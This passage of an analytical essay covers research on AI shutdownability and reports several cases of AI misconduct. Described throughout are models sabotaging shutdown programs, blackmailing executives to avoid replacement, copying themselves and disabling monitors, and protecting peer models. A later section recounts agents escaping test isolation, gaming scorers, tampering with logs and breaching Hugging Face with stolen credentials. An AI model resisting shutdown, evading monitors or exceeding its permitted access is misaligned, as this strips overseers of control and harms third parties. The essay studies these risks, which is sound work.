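Designers could instead keep adjusting the value of shutdown so that it is always worth as much to the agent as continuing. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe Stuart Armstrong's proposal to do this with a correcting term. The agent then gains nothing by causing or preventing a press of the shutdown button, but it also gains nothing from having a working button. It would take the button apart if that freed a little electricity for its task, and it would have no reason to repair the button if it broke.

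The correction can also create a new incentive to cause shutdown, depending on how designers calculate it. Suppose a conjecture is equally likely to be easy, in which case the prover scores 1, or hard, in which case it scores 0. If someone presses the button, the correction gives the prover the average score it gets when nobody does. That average is 0.5 if presses are unrelated to difficulty. But if the prover can get its operators to press the button whenever the conjecture is hard and never when it is easy, its average score without a press is 1. A press then also gives it 1, so its expected score doubles.

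### Thornley's theorem

In 2024, Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad restates. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. Thornley assumes six things about it:

1. Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
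3. It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
4. It doesn't care how probability is divided between prospects that it ranks equally.
5. It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects afterward. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes the safe case, in which the agent has neither preference, as a "knife edge".

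Some researchers have proposed agents that prefer to be shut down. In 2016, Martin, Everitt and Hutter described an agent that gets a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where its reward is zero. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls this agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut down as soon as it could. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggested in 2025 that people could get such an agent to do useful work by making shutdown depend on it. If the agent found a way to shut down without doing the work, it would stop running, which is better than running out of control. But it might achieve this by threatening people until they switched it off.

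### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference about when it shuts down. The knife edge is narrow only if the agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that a slight improvement to either of two equally ranked options breaks the tie. People's preferences are often incomplete. Thornley's example is someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

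A trajectory is one possible life of an agent, from its first action to its last. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates as POST. He defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. A POST-agent that wanted paperclips would always choose the life with more paperclips if two lives were equally long, but it would choose at random between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with a million.

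In practice, an agent rarely knows exactly when it will shut down. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule for uncertain cases, which he calls Neutrality+. If options X and Y both leave some chance of each length $l$ in the same finite set, the agent chooses X when

$$\sum_l u(X\mid l) > \sum_l u(Y\mid l),$$

where $u(X\mid l)$ is its expected utility from X if its life has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula. The agent therefore behaves like a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment, and it won't pay anything to run for longer.

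For example, suppose an agent writing a legal brief has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, when its brief would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It could spend time writing a script that lowers the chance of an early shutdown to 25 per cent, but its brief would then score only 1 after an early shutdown or 7 after a late one. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser writes it. A neutral agent gives the two shutdown times equal weight, so it compares 3 + 9 with 1 + 7 and does not write the script.

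Clark's argument that even a benevolent agent might manipulate the people who can override it assumes complete preferences, as Clark points out, so it does not apply here. A more common worry is that agents would complete their preferences to avoid bad trades. Someone with Thornley's tastes might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off than she started. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but engineers only need to know that an agent can do it.

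Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make agents do what people want and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks POST would be easier to train than either of those traits, because the trainer only needs to see how long the agent ran. Penalising resistance is harder because the trainer has to judge what people would object to. An agent can delay its shutdown by manipulating a user or by satisfying her, and only manipulation counts as resistance.

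*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with that of the off-switch game and argues that a safe agent needs both incomplete preferences and uncertainty about what people want.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents with a reward function called DReST, which discourages them from repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. An agent plays many rounds in the same small world and can't remember earlier rounds. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns it a reward of

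$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a life of the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two possible lengths of life, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, choosing a long life again multiplies its reward by 0.81, and choosing a short one multiplies it by about 1.23. The agent gets more reward by varying its choices, but without a memory it can't alternate between them. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for such an agent is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time it has.

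Cullen and colleagues tried the DReST method on neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grids of up to 25 squares and tested them on 200 new ones, each with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chose the same run length, to 1, for one that chose both lengths equally often. Usefulness was the share of coins an agent collected out of those available in the run length it chose. With two standard learning algorithms, DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0. The DReST agents also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64, possibly because acting randomly kept them from memorising the training grids.

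The first results for language models looked almost perfect, with a neutrality score of 0.96, but the researchers later found that the order of the options partly explained some of these results. An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested four larger models with the options in random order. In a typical prompt, the model could shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scored 5 or after 100,000 steps with one that scored 9. It could also choose a worse analysis at either shutdown time. Models trained with DReST had neutrality scores of 0.65 to 0.88, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for ordinary training, and they still nearly always chose the better analysis for the shutdown time they picked.

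The researchers then gave the models problems like the legal brief, none of which had appeared in training. In the low-gain version, delaying shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model paid to delay shutdown.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary training | Low-gain test, DReST |
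|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered every figure, and not just by making the models more random, since pure randomness would move the figures towards 50 per cent and two fell below that. The models also still accepted a later or earlier shutdown in at least 91 per cent of answers when this improved their work. Even so, on the main test all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two thirds of their answers or more. These were also fairly small models choosing between written options. Experiments such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests whether AI agents halt when asked, give more direct evidence of what agents do.

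### Doubts about neutral agents

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much value. An agent that chooses at random between the analyses worth 5 and 9 gets 7 on average, though it could get 9 every time. If the longer life allowed an analysis worth 900, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. This loss doesn't show up in the experiments, because they measure usefulness separately for each length of life.

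Thornley answers that agents in the wider world would rarely face such a choice. Nearly everything they could do leaves some chance that they run for any given length of time before shutdown, so they would follow Neutrality+ instead of choosing at random. This avoids much of the loss in usefulness, but not all of it. In the legal brief example, the neutral agent accepts an expected score of 5.1 instead of 5.5. By the same rule, a neutral robot wouldn't spend anything to protect itself from an accident just to keep working, even if its owners wanted it to. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much work neutral agents get done overall.

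Thorstad also doubts that people need such an unusual agent. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to ignoring the request, and that objection would violate the sixth assumption. To avoid catastrophe, an agent need only shut down when asked in cases where continuing would be catastrophic.

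Thornley argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this dislike only if their agents were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and to resist requests to stop. He answers Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown in unfamiliar situations by arguing that modern systems apply what they learn to new cases. Just as a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests should usually honour an unfamiliar one.

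The point about new cases is a good reason to expect that ordinary training will often work. It is less helpful in the case Thornley designed his proposal for, in which training has failed and the agent cares mainly about something like paperclips. A request from a worried operator gives that agent no new information about how to make paperclips. Cullen and colleagues admit that making POST reliable may be just as hard as giving an agent good goals, and they plan to compare the two.

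An agent might also shut down willingly but leave other programs running. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only when any subagents it has created have stopped too. A reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone does not rule out subagents, because an agent would create them if they helped enough no matter when it was shut down. The reply adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them, so people could probably find them. But a program the agent wrote from scratch might not be neutral.

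## What tests and incidents with current AI systems show

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave several language models simple maths problems to solve, but did not give them the goal of staying on. Partway through, each model received a warning that the computer it was using would shut down if it asked for the next problem. The model could run commands on that computer, so it could either let the shutdown happen or interfere with the program that would carry it out.

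In the early trials reported in Chin (2026), *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when nothing in its instructions told it to accept the shutdown. Adding one sentence that told it to "allow yourself to be shut down" reduced this to 7 of 100, but in those seven runs o3 disobeyed an order that most people would find clear. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models nearly always let the shutdown go ahead.

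Palisade repeated the test in October 2025 with firmer wording. One prompt told models that they had to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, most models resisted less often, but the rate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Chin puts Grok 4's rate with the firmer wording at about 90 per cent.

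Palisade also found that models resisted more often when it told them they would never run again. In December 2025 it ran a similar test with a robot. As before, instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not end it.

### Clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test, mainly of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect a series of maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. Along with the third problem, it received a warning that its next request would shut down the machine. It had not yet submitted anything, so accepting the shutdown meant failing the task.

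The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. They counted even a quick look through the files beforehand as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

| What the instructions said | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
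| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown, and the order to shut down comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates Gemini's resistance to shutdown, because it often only tried to save its work or submit its answers early. But in some of the runs where it had instructions to comply, it tried to stop the shutdown program from working. Whenever it failed to comply in that version of the test, it cited the need to finish the task or at least keep its progress in its written reasoning.

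OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when the instructions put shutdown first, and when the shutdown came after the task. The researchers ran those tests 500 times. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear in more runs or in a different environment.

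The result for shutdown after the task fits LeCun's point about the coffee robot once it has delivered the coffee. The results for shutdown during the task support Russell, since some models interfered even though they had no instruction to survive.

Palisade's larger study still found resistance after it clarified its instructions, so Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, where it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. One difference was that Google DeepMind also told the model to keep requesting the next problem, because in some runs the model had stopped issuing commands, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Google DeepMind's strict measure would count that misunderstanding as a failure. Such misunderstandings can't explain the sabotage that Palisade counted, and Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

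Gemini's reasoning also often suggests uncertainty about whether the shutdown was real. It raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdown, and in 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs with an instruction to comply. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room. If you were about to pick up a key and a voice announced that taking it would end the game early, you might assume that the real puzzle was how to take the key anyway. A reader of the study preferred to compare it to a maths quiz at which you have been told to let anyone who asks take your pen, and few people would then hide the pen.

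Google DeepMind concluded that the behaviour came from unclear instructions and was better evidence of the risk of accidents than of models pursuing their own goals. It did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought results in this environment depended too much on wording to measure one.

Another reader objected that the model had still worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. On this view, the clearer instructions succeeded because current models prioritize following instructions over finishing the task. An agent would not need a lasting wish to survive, because it could work out again that staying on is useful whenever someone gave it a new goal. A third participant replied that he would worry much less about such an agent, because if its goals come from its instructions, developers can add an instruction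 that letting people switch it off always comes first.

I would not need to choose between them to see where they differ.

Both readers accept that the models reasoned they had to stay on to finish the task. They disagree about whether people could write enough such instructions. The second reader expected that a rule about shutdown would not stop an agent from, say, reporting its user to the government, and that nobody could list every such action in advance.

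### Blackmail and replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one test, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal.

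In a simulation, several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled plans to shut them down. The blogger chorrocks gives blackmail rates as high as 96 per cent in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*. The legal scholar Peter Salib noted that nearly every model was willing to try blackmail or corporate espionage, and that some let a person die in the simulation. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), he treats the results as a sign that worries about rogue AI no longer belong only to science fiction.

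Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goal did not conflict with the company's. This is harder to explain as a dispute over goals and is some evidence of a preference for survival. But these models still had work to do for the company, and replacement would have stopped them from doing it.

Anthropic also told the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information, which made the behaviour less common but did not end it. Google DeepMind ended resistance completely when it told its models, in its clearest instructions, that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task. This removed the reason to resist, which Anthropic's ban on certain methods left in place.

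Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. When Gemini resisted shutdown in the maths test, it often suspected that the shutdown was part of a game. So researchers can't assume that models would behave better, or worse, outside the laboratory.

Later Claude models resorted to blackmail much less often in the test. Chin reports that in May 2026 Anthropic described reducing Claude's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. More recent models score at or near zero. This is real progress, but a low score means less when the test has been public for a year, because developers know what to train for.

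Anthropic found other worrying behaviour in its later tests, including secretly tampering with computer code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin infers that fixing one bad behaviour leaves the underlying motive in place, and that it then reappears in another form, but the examples don't establish this. A model that helps a user commit fraud may be too obedient, which is nearly the opposite of protecting itself against people.

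In an earlier set of tests, reported in December 2024, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, looked for escape attempts by OpenAI's o1. Apollo gave the model a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that its developers would soon replace it. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs and tried to disable a system that was monitoring it in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable the monitoring fell below 1 per cent. Apollo wanted to know whether the model could recognise such a strategy, so these figures are a poor guide to how often it would use one in ordinary work.

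Accounts of such tests often leave out what the researchers did. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* gives the example of a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it went online, hired a person and deceived them by claiming to have poor eyesight. The transcripts show that GPT-4 did invent the claim about its eyesight, but that researchers had told it to hire someone and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card.

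### Models that protect other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of working well together. Dawn Song, whose team ran the experiments, said the prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task.

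Google DeepMind had reached a different result when it tested whether models would scheme to preserve themselves. The behaviour almost disappeared when the prompts did not stress the model's goal, and its researchers added that companies hardly ever stress goals this way in real prompts. The two findings are compatible, since DeepMind's concerns a model's own survival and the other concerns a partner's. Together, though, they make it difficult to treat all shutdown resistance as a means to an assigned goal, because a model does little for its own task by rescuing another model that isn't helping with it.

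The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers thought the models might have learned the behaviour from human writing, in which people protect their families and sometimes strangers. In a second article, Fortune (2026) quoted them as suggesting that the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents, or even "something resembling AI solidarity". If so, training a model to be considerate might make it harder to use as a monitor of other models.

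### Reasoning, imitation, ambiguity or habit

Means-end reasoning is the simplest explanation for the results of the maths tests. The models interfered when a shutdown would have kept them from finishing the task, and stopped interfering when it no longer would. But this doesn't explain why models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again, because a shutdown in the middle of the test ends the task whether or not the model runs again later.

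Russell's coffee robot needed no survival instinct, but he now puts more weight on AI systems picking one up by imitating people. In a talk reported in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said developers are in effect producing "imitation humans". The people who wrote the training data wanted to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so he expects systems that imitate them to end up with the same objectives. He said we know "for a fact" that AI systems have a strong instinct for self-preservation, and cited the blackmail tests.

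Those tests do not establish that much. The coffee robot would also blackmail an engineer if it expected this to keep it running long enough to fetch the coffee. Better evidence for imitation is that models protected other models, and that Anthropic reduced blackmail by using stories about well-behaved AI. chorrocks suggests that the models were completing a pattern familiar from science fiction, in which a threatened machine fights back. If imitation is the main cause, a model might value survival for its own sake or only play a character who does. In either case, survival would not be an instrumental goal, so the experiments would give little support to Omohundro's argument, although the behaviour could be just as dangerous.

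Harari has suggested another source, saying that survival is practically the first thing any developing entity learns. Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, disputed the comparison with evolution in an essay for The Conversation. According to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, he pointed out that natural selection is a historical process and does not instruct any individual rabbit to stay alive. A rabbit also has to keep rebuilding itself. Its gut lining absorbs food, which the rabbit uses to replace that lining within days. An AI system that alters a shutdown program does nothing comparable to keep itself in existence.

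Marshall's argument is a good reason not to attribute a model's behaviour to an animal-like will to live. It doesn't weaken the argument about subgoals, which doesn't depend on the agent being alive. Marshall considers it an open question why some models resisted shutdown after researchers told them that allowing it took priority.

Ambiguous instructions clearly matter, since changes in wording raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 per cent. But ambiguity explains only why a model had a choice to make, not why it would choose the task over the shutdown. A person who was unsure might have stopped to ask. Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain why Grok 4 resisted slightly more after Palisade made the instructions firmer.

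Palisade suggested that training might supply the missing preference. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, and on maths and coding problems the reward often depends mainly on the final answer. A model that got around an obstacle would therefore earn more reward than one that gave up, and training would strengthen whatever made it succeed. ScienceAlert reported that Palisade's researchers thought a drive to complete the task was a more likely explanation than a will to survive. This explanation also fits the large differences between companies' models, which were presumably trained differently.

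Two experiments could help separate these explanations. In the first, the warning would say that the maths program will close but the model will keep running. If the model had interfered to finish the task, or out of a habit of removing obstacles, it would do so about as often as before, but if it had been imitating people's fear of death, it would interfere less often. In the second, the warning would say that the shutdown will end the model's run but another model will finish the problems equally well. Resisting would then do nothing for the task, so continued resistance would point to imitation, or to a habit so broad that it no longer depended on the task.

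To distinguish reasoning from habit, researchers could design a test in which interfering with shutdown makes the model less likely to complete its task, and tell the model so. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task should then stop resisting, while one that resists out of habit might continue. Researchers could also test the same model at several stages of training. If it began to resist only after developers started rewarding it for completed tasks, imitation of human text could hardly be the whole explanation. If ambiguous instructions were the whole explanation, a clear order of priorities would remove the resistance in every version of the test.

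On present evidence, reasoning about an unfinished task, combined with unclear priorities, explains most of what Gemini and the OpenAI models did in the maths tests. It does not explain Grok 4's behaviour or why models protected other models. The explanations also overlap. Training might reward a habit of avoiding interruption because the habit is useful for so many tasks. The usefulness of staying on would then explain the habit even if the model never reasoned about it.

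### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the temptations in the experiments, this incident was not arranged by researchers. OpenAI describes it in its technical report of August 2026. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and each agent worked in a separate environment that should have cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

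*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

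Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside an OpenAI service for installing software. Many of the agents believed that their tasks were impossible. They shared tools and divided up the work. One agent issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others.

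Agents turned to Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold solutions to their tasks, and about 700 took part. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on the company's live servers, gained access to internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do and behaving rather cautiously.

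Little of this behavior was visibly aimed at survival. One agent created a lasting account on the internal service, and after OpenAI shut down and rebuilt that service, agents soon had a new message board. These steps preserved the agents' access and ability to communicate, but they would not have kept any particular agent running.

Resources mattered much more. The agents sought internet access, other people's credentials, administrator rights and one another's help, all to complete their tasks or appear to have done so. On 10 July, for example, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them for the other agents to use.

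Similar behavior had appeared earlier, in May, when OpenAI was training agents on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet and another needed a file of protein data. Neither could reach the material it needed, and they too sought internet access or help from other agents. Three quite different tasks thus led to some of the same subgoals, as Bostrom's convergence thesis would predict.

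This is still limited support. All the agents worked on similar systems and met the same obstacle, so their similar workarounds aren't surprising. They also sought access for particular tasks, far short of the unlimited expansion that Bostrom expects of a superintelligence without rivals.

Training may have contributed as well. OpenAI says that the research model's training took place partly while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access were available. If agents that used them got better results, training would have rewarded their use. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI blamed four kinds of behaviour:

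- reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended work
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- the adoption of other agents' goals

Arepo resists Cotra's explanation, instrumental convergence, but it is compatible with this list. Internet access was useful for many tasks, so agents could have come to seek it by reasoning, by habit or by both.

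Some agents refused to continue for ethical reasons, but others continued in their place. Refusals would have protected Hugging Face only if nearly every agent had refused. If nine in ten of the 1,200 agents had refused, 120 would still have been available.

### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had about two months of warning. On 8 May, the agent with the spreadsheet tried to bypass the block on internet access and failed. On 12 May, the agent that wanted the protein data left a note asking any other agent that had the file to share it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

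On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity then overloaded the internal service, which failed on 4 July. The next day, investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service.

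OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were using the internet again a day later. The leaders handling the response did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why their communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice the signs and to act on them.

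OpenAI built the barriers because it had foreseen that a model might try to reach the internet. But it seems not to have foreseen that agents would keep looking for new ways through after it closed the old ones, or that one agent's discovery would quickly become available to hundreds of others. Fixing individual weaknesses was not enough while the agents' tasks still gave them a reason to find more.

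Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, told the company and began containing the agents. By then a week had passed since the main attack. OpenAI has since planned stronger isolation for its research systems, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

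OpenAI also says that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the incident is stronger evidence that OpenAI did not use the controls it had than that people cannot control such agents. OpenAI left some of them off because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, but a company that tests its most capable models with fewer safeguards takes its greatest risk during the tests.

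The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. This excluded the events of May, when the agents may have learned to rely on one another. The investigators also used AI models to help read the records, and Wijk found these models "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations.

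METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already described 44 other incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, some made up results and some tried to hide what they had done. These incidents show that the problem was not limited to one model or company, but we don't know how common it was because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

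METR wants outside researchers to have access to the models involved in serious incidents and to their training data. The researchers could then rerun an incident under different conditions and trace the behaviour to particular parts of the training. METR also wants them to find out whether an agent that misbehaved would have done something worse given the opportunity.

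## The comparison with apes, and why superior intelligence might surprise and overpower people

OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the summer of 2026, but once it understood, it could begin to contain them. According to premises 4 and 5, people could neither foresee how a far more capable system would act nor stop it. No superintelligence exists to test, so proponents argue from other cases in which one side is much more intelligent than the other, most often humans and apes.

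### The gorilla problem

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes how the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise, about ten million years ago, to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have, in Russell's words, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He attributes people's control over other species to their intelligence. His "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that included substantially more intelligent machines.

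Bostrom had made the same comparison in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would similarly depend on what a superintelligence did. He also pointed out that people have an advantage because they get to build the machine, whereas the ancestors of gorillas had no say in what humans would be like.

Both halves of the argument are older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the opponents of machinery fear that people will come to rank no higher beside machines than animals do beside people. Russell also quotes Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, who complained about mechanical calculators in 1847 and worried that improved machines might "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind". This worry is close to premise 4.

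Russell's own case for premise 4 is partly that people could not test a superintelligence the way they test a self-driving car. Engineers can anticipate many of the car's failures, and they find others in simulators or on test drives with a professional driver ready to take over. With a superintelligence that could affect the whole world, people would have no simulator and no second attempt. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that does so, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates. He thinks it would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, for people to anticipate and rule out every such method.

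For premise 5, he argues that a machine with ever better models of how people make decisions would "anticipate and defeat our every move". He expects that a superintelligence would generally get its way if its goals conflicted with a person's.

### The analogy as an argument

Written out in steps, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Humans largely determine what happens to gorillas, and gorillas have little influence on what happens to humans.
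2. This is because humans are much more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than humans.
4. It would therefore largely determine what happened to humans.

The comparison with gorillas works only if step 2 is true and greater intelligence would have the same effect when humans are the less intelligent side. People don't have to resemble gorillas in any other way. Most critics dispute step 2 because they think humans owe their position more to cumulative culture than to individual intelligence.

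Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, attacked step 3 by arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes Russell's answer, which is that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's standard, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that hasn't helped chimpanzees. Russell's answer refutes the claim that the comparison is meaningless. It doesn't identify which abilities gave people their advantage over chimpanzees, and someone would need to know that to judge whether a particular machine had the same kind of advantage.

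Step 4, the claim about dependence, is the conclusion that the gorillas' situation supports best. Dependence is compatible with a good outcome. Rangers and vets have helped the mountain gorilla population grow since the 1980s, and those gorillas depend on people as much as the ones whose forests people cut down.

Proponents often also infer that people could not foresee a superintelligence's methods. Gorillas can't foresee what a logging company will do, but they have never studied people in order to predict them, as researchers study AI systems. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how well people could predict a superintelligence if they tried.

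The further conclusion that people could not resist a superintelligence doesn't follow from a lack of foresight, since a gorilla that has no idea what a rifle is can still injure the hunter who carries it. Foresight doesn't guarantee successful resistance either, because a chess player may see checkmate coming and have no move that prevents it. Gorillas have declined as a species partly because they can't organise against hunters and loggers across a whole region. People can organise, and they can prepare before the machine exists. The analogy supports premise 5 only if a superintelligence's advantage over organised and forewarned people would be about as decisive as people's advantage over gorillas.

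### Harm without hostility

People have harmed gorillas mainly by hunting them and by clearing their forests for farms, timber and mines. Hardly anyone who did this wanted gorillas to die out. In an essay excerpted by Afflictor, Lyle Cantor wrote similarly that people don't hate chimpanzees but "just see higher value arrangements of the earth and water they need to survive".

This matters to proponents because it answers people who think a machine would have to be malicious or domineering to be dangerous. The loggers harmed gorillas without the drive to dominate that LeCun and Zador doubted machines would have. A superintelligence might have a use for the matter in people's bodies, as a hunter wants the gorilla itself, or it might want only the space and energy that people live on, as a farmer wants only the gorilla's land.

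Gorillas also lost their forest without a decisive battle, as people cleared it a little at a time. In *Erewhon*, the machines' opponents expect to lose their freedom in a similar way, "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". If people lost control of AI gradually, they might never have an obvious moment to fight back.

Many people did come to value gorillas, though, and passed laws to protect them. By then gorilla numbers had already fallen a long way, and people have often put other interests first. We therefore can't conclude from the comparison that a superintelligence would destroy people unless we add premise 3, that its goals would conflict with theirs and that it would give their welfare too little weight.

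### How much more intelligent a machine might be

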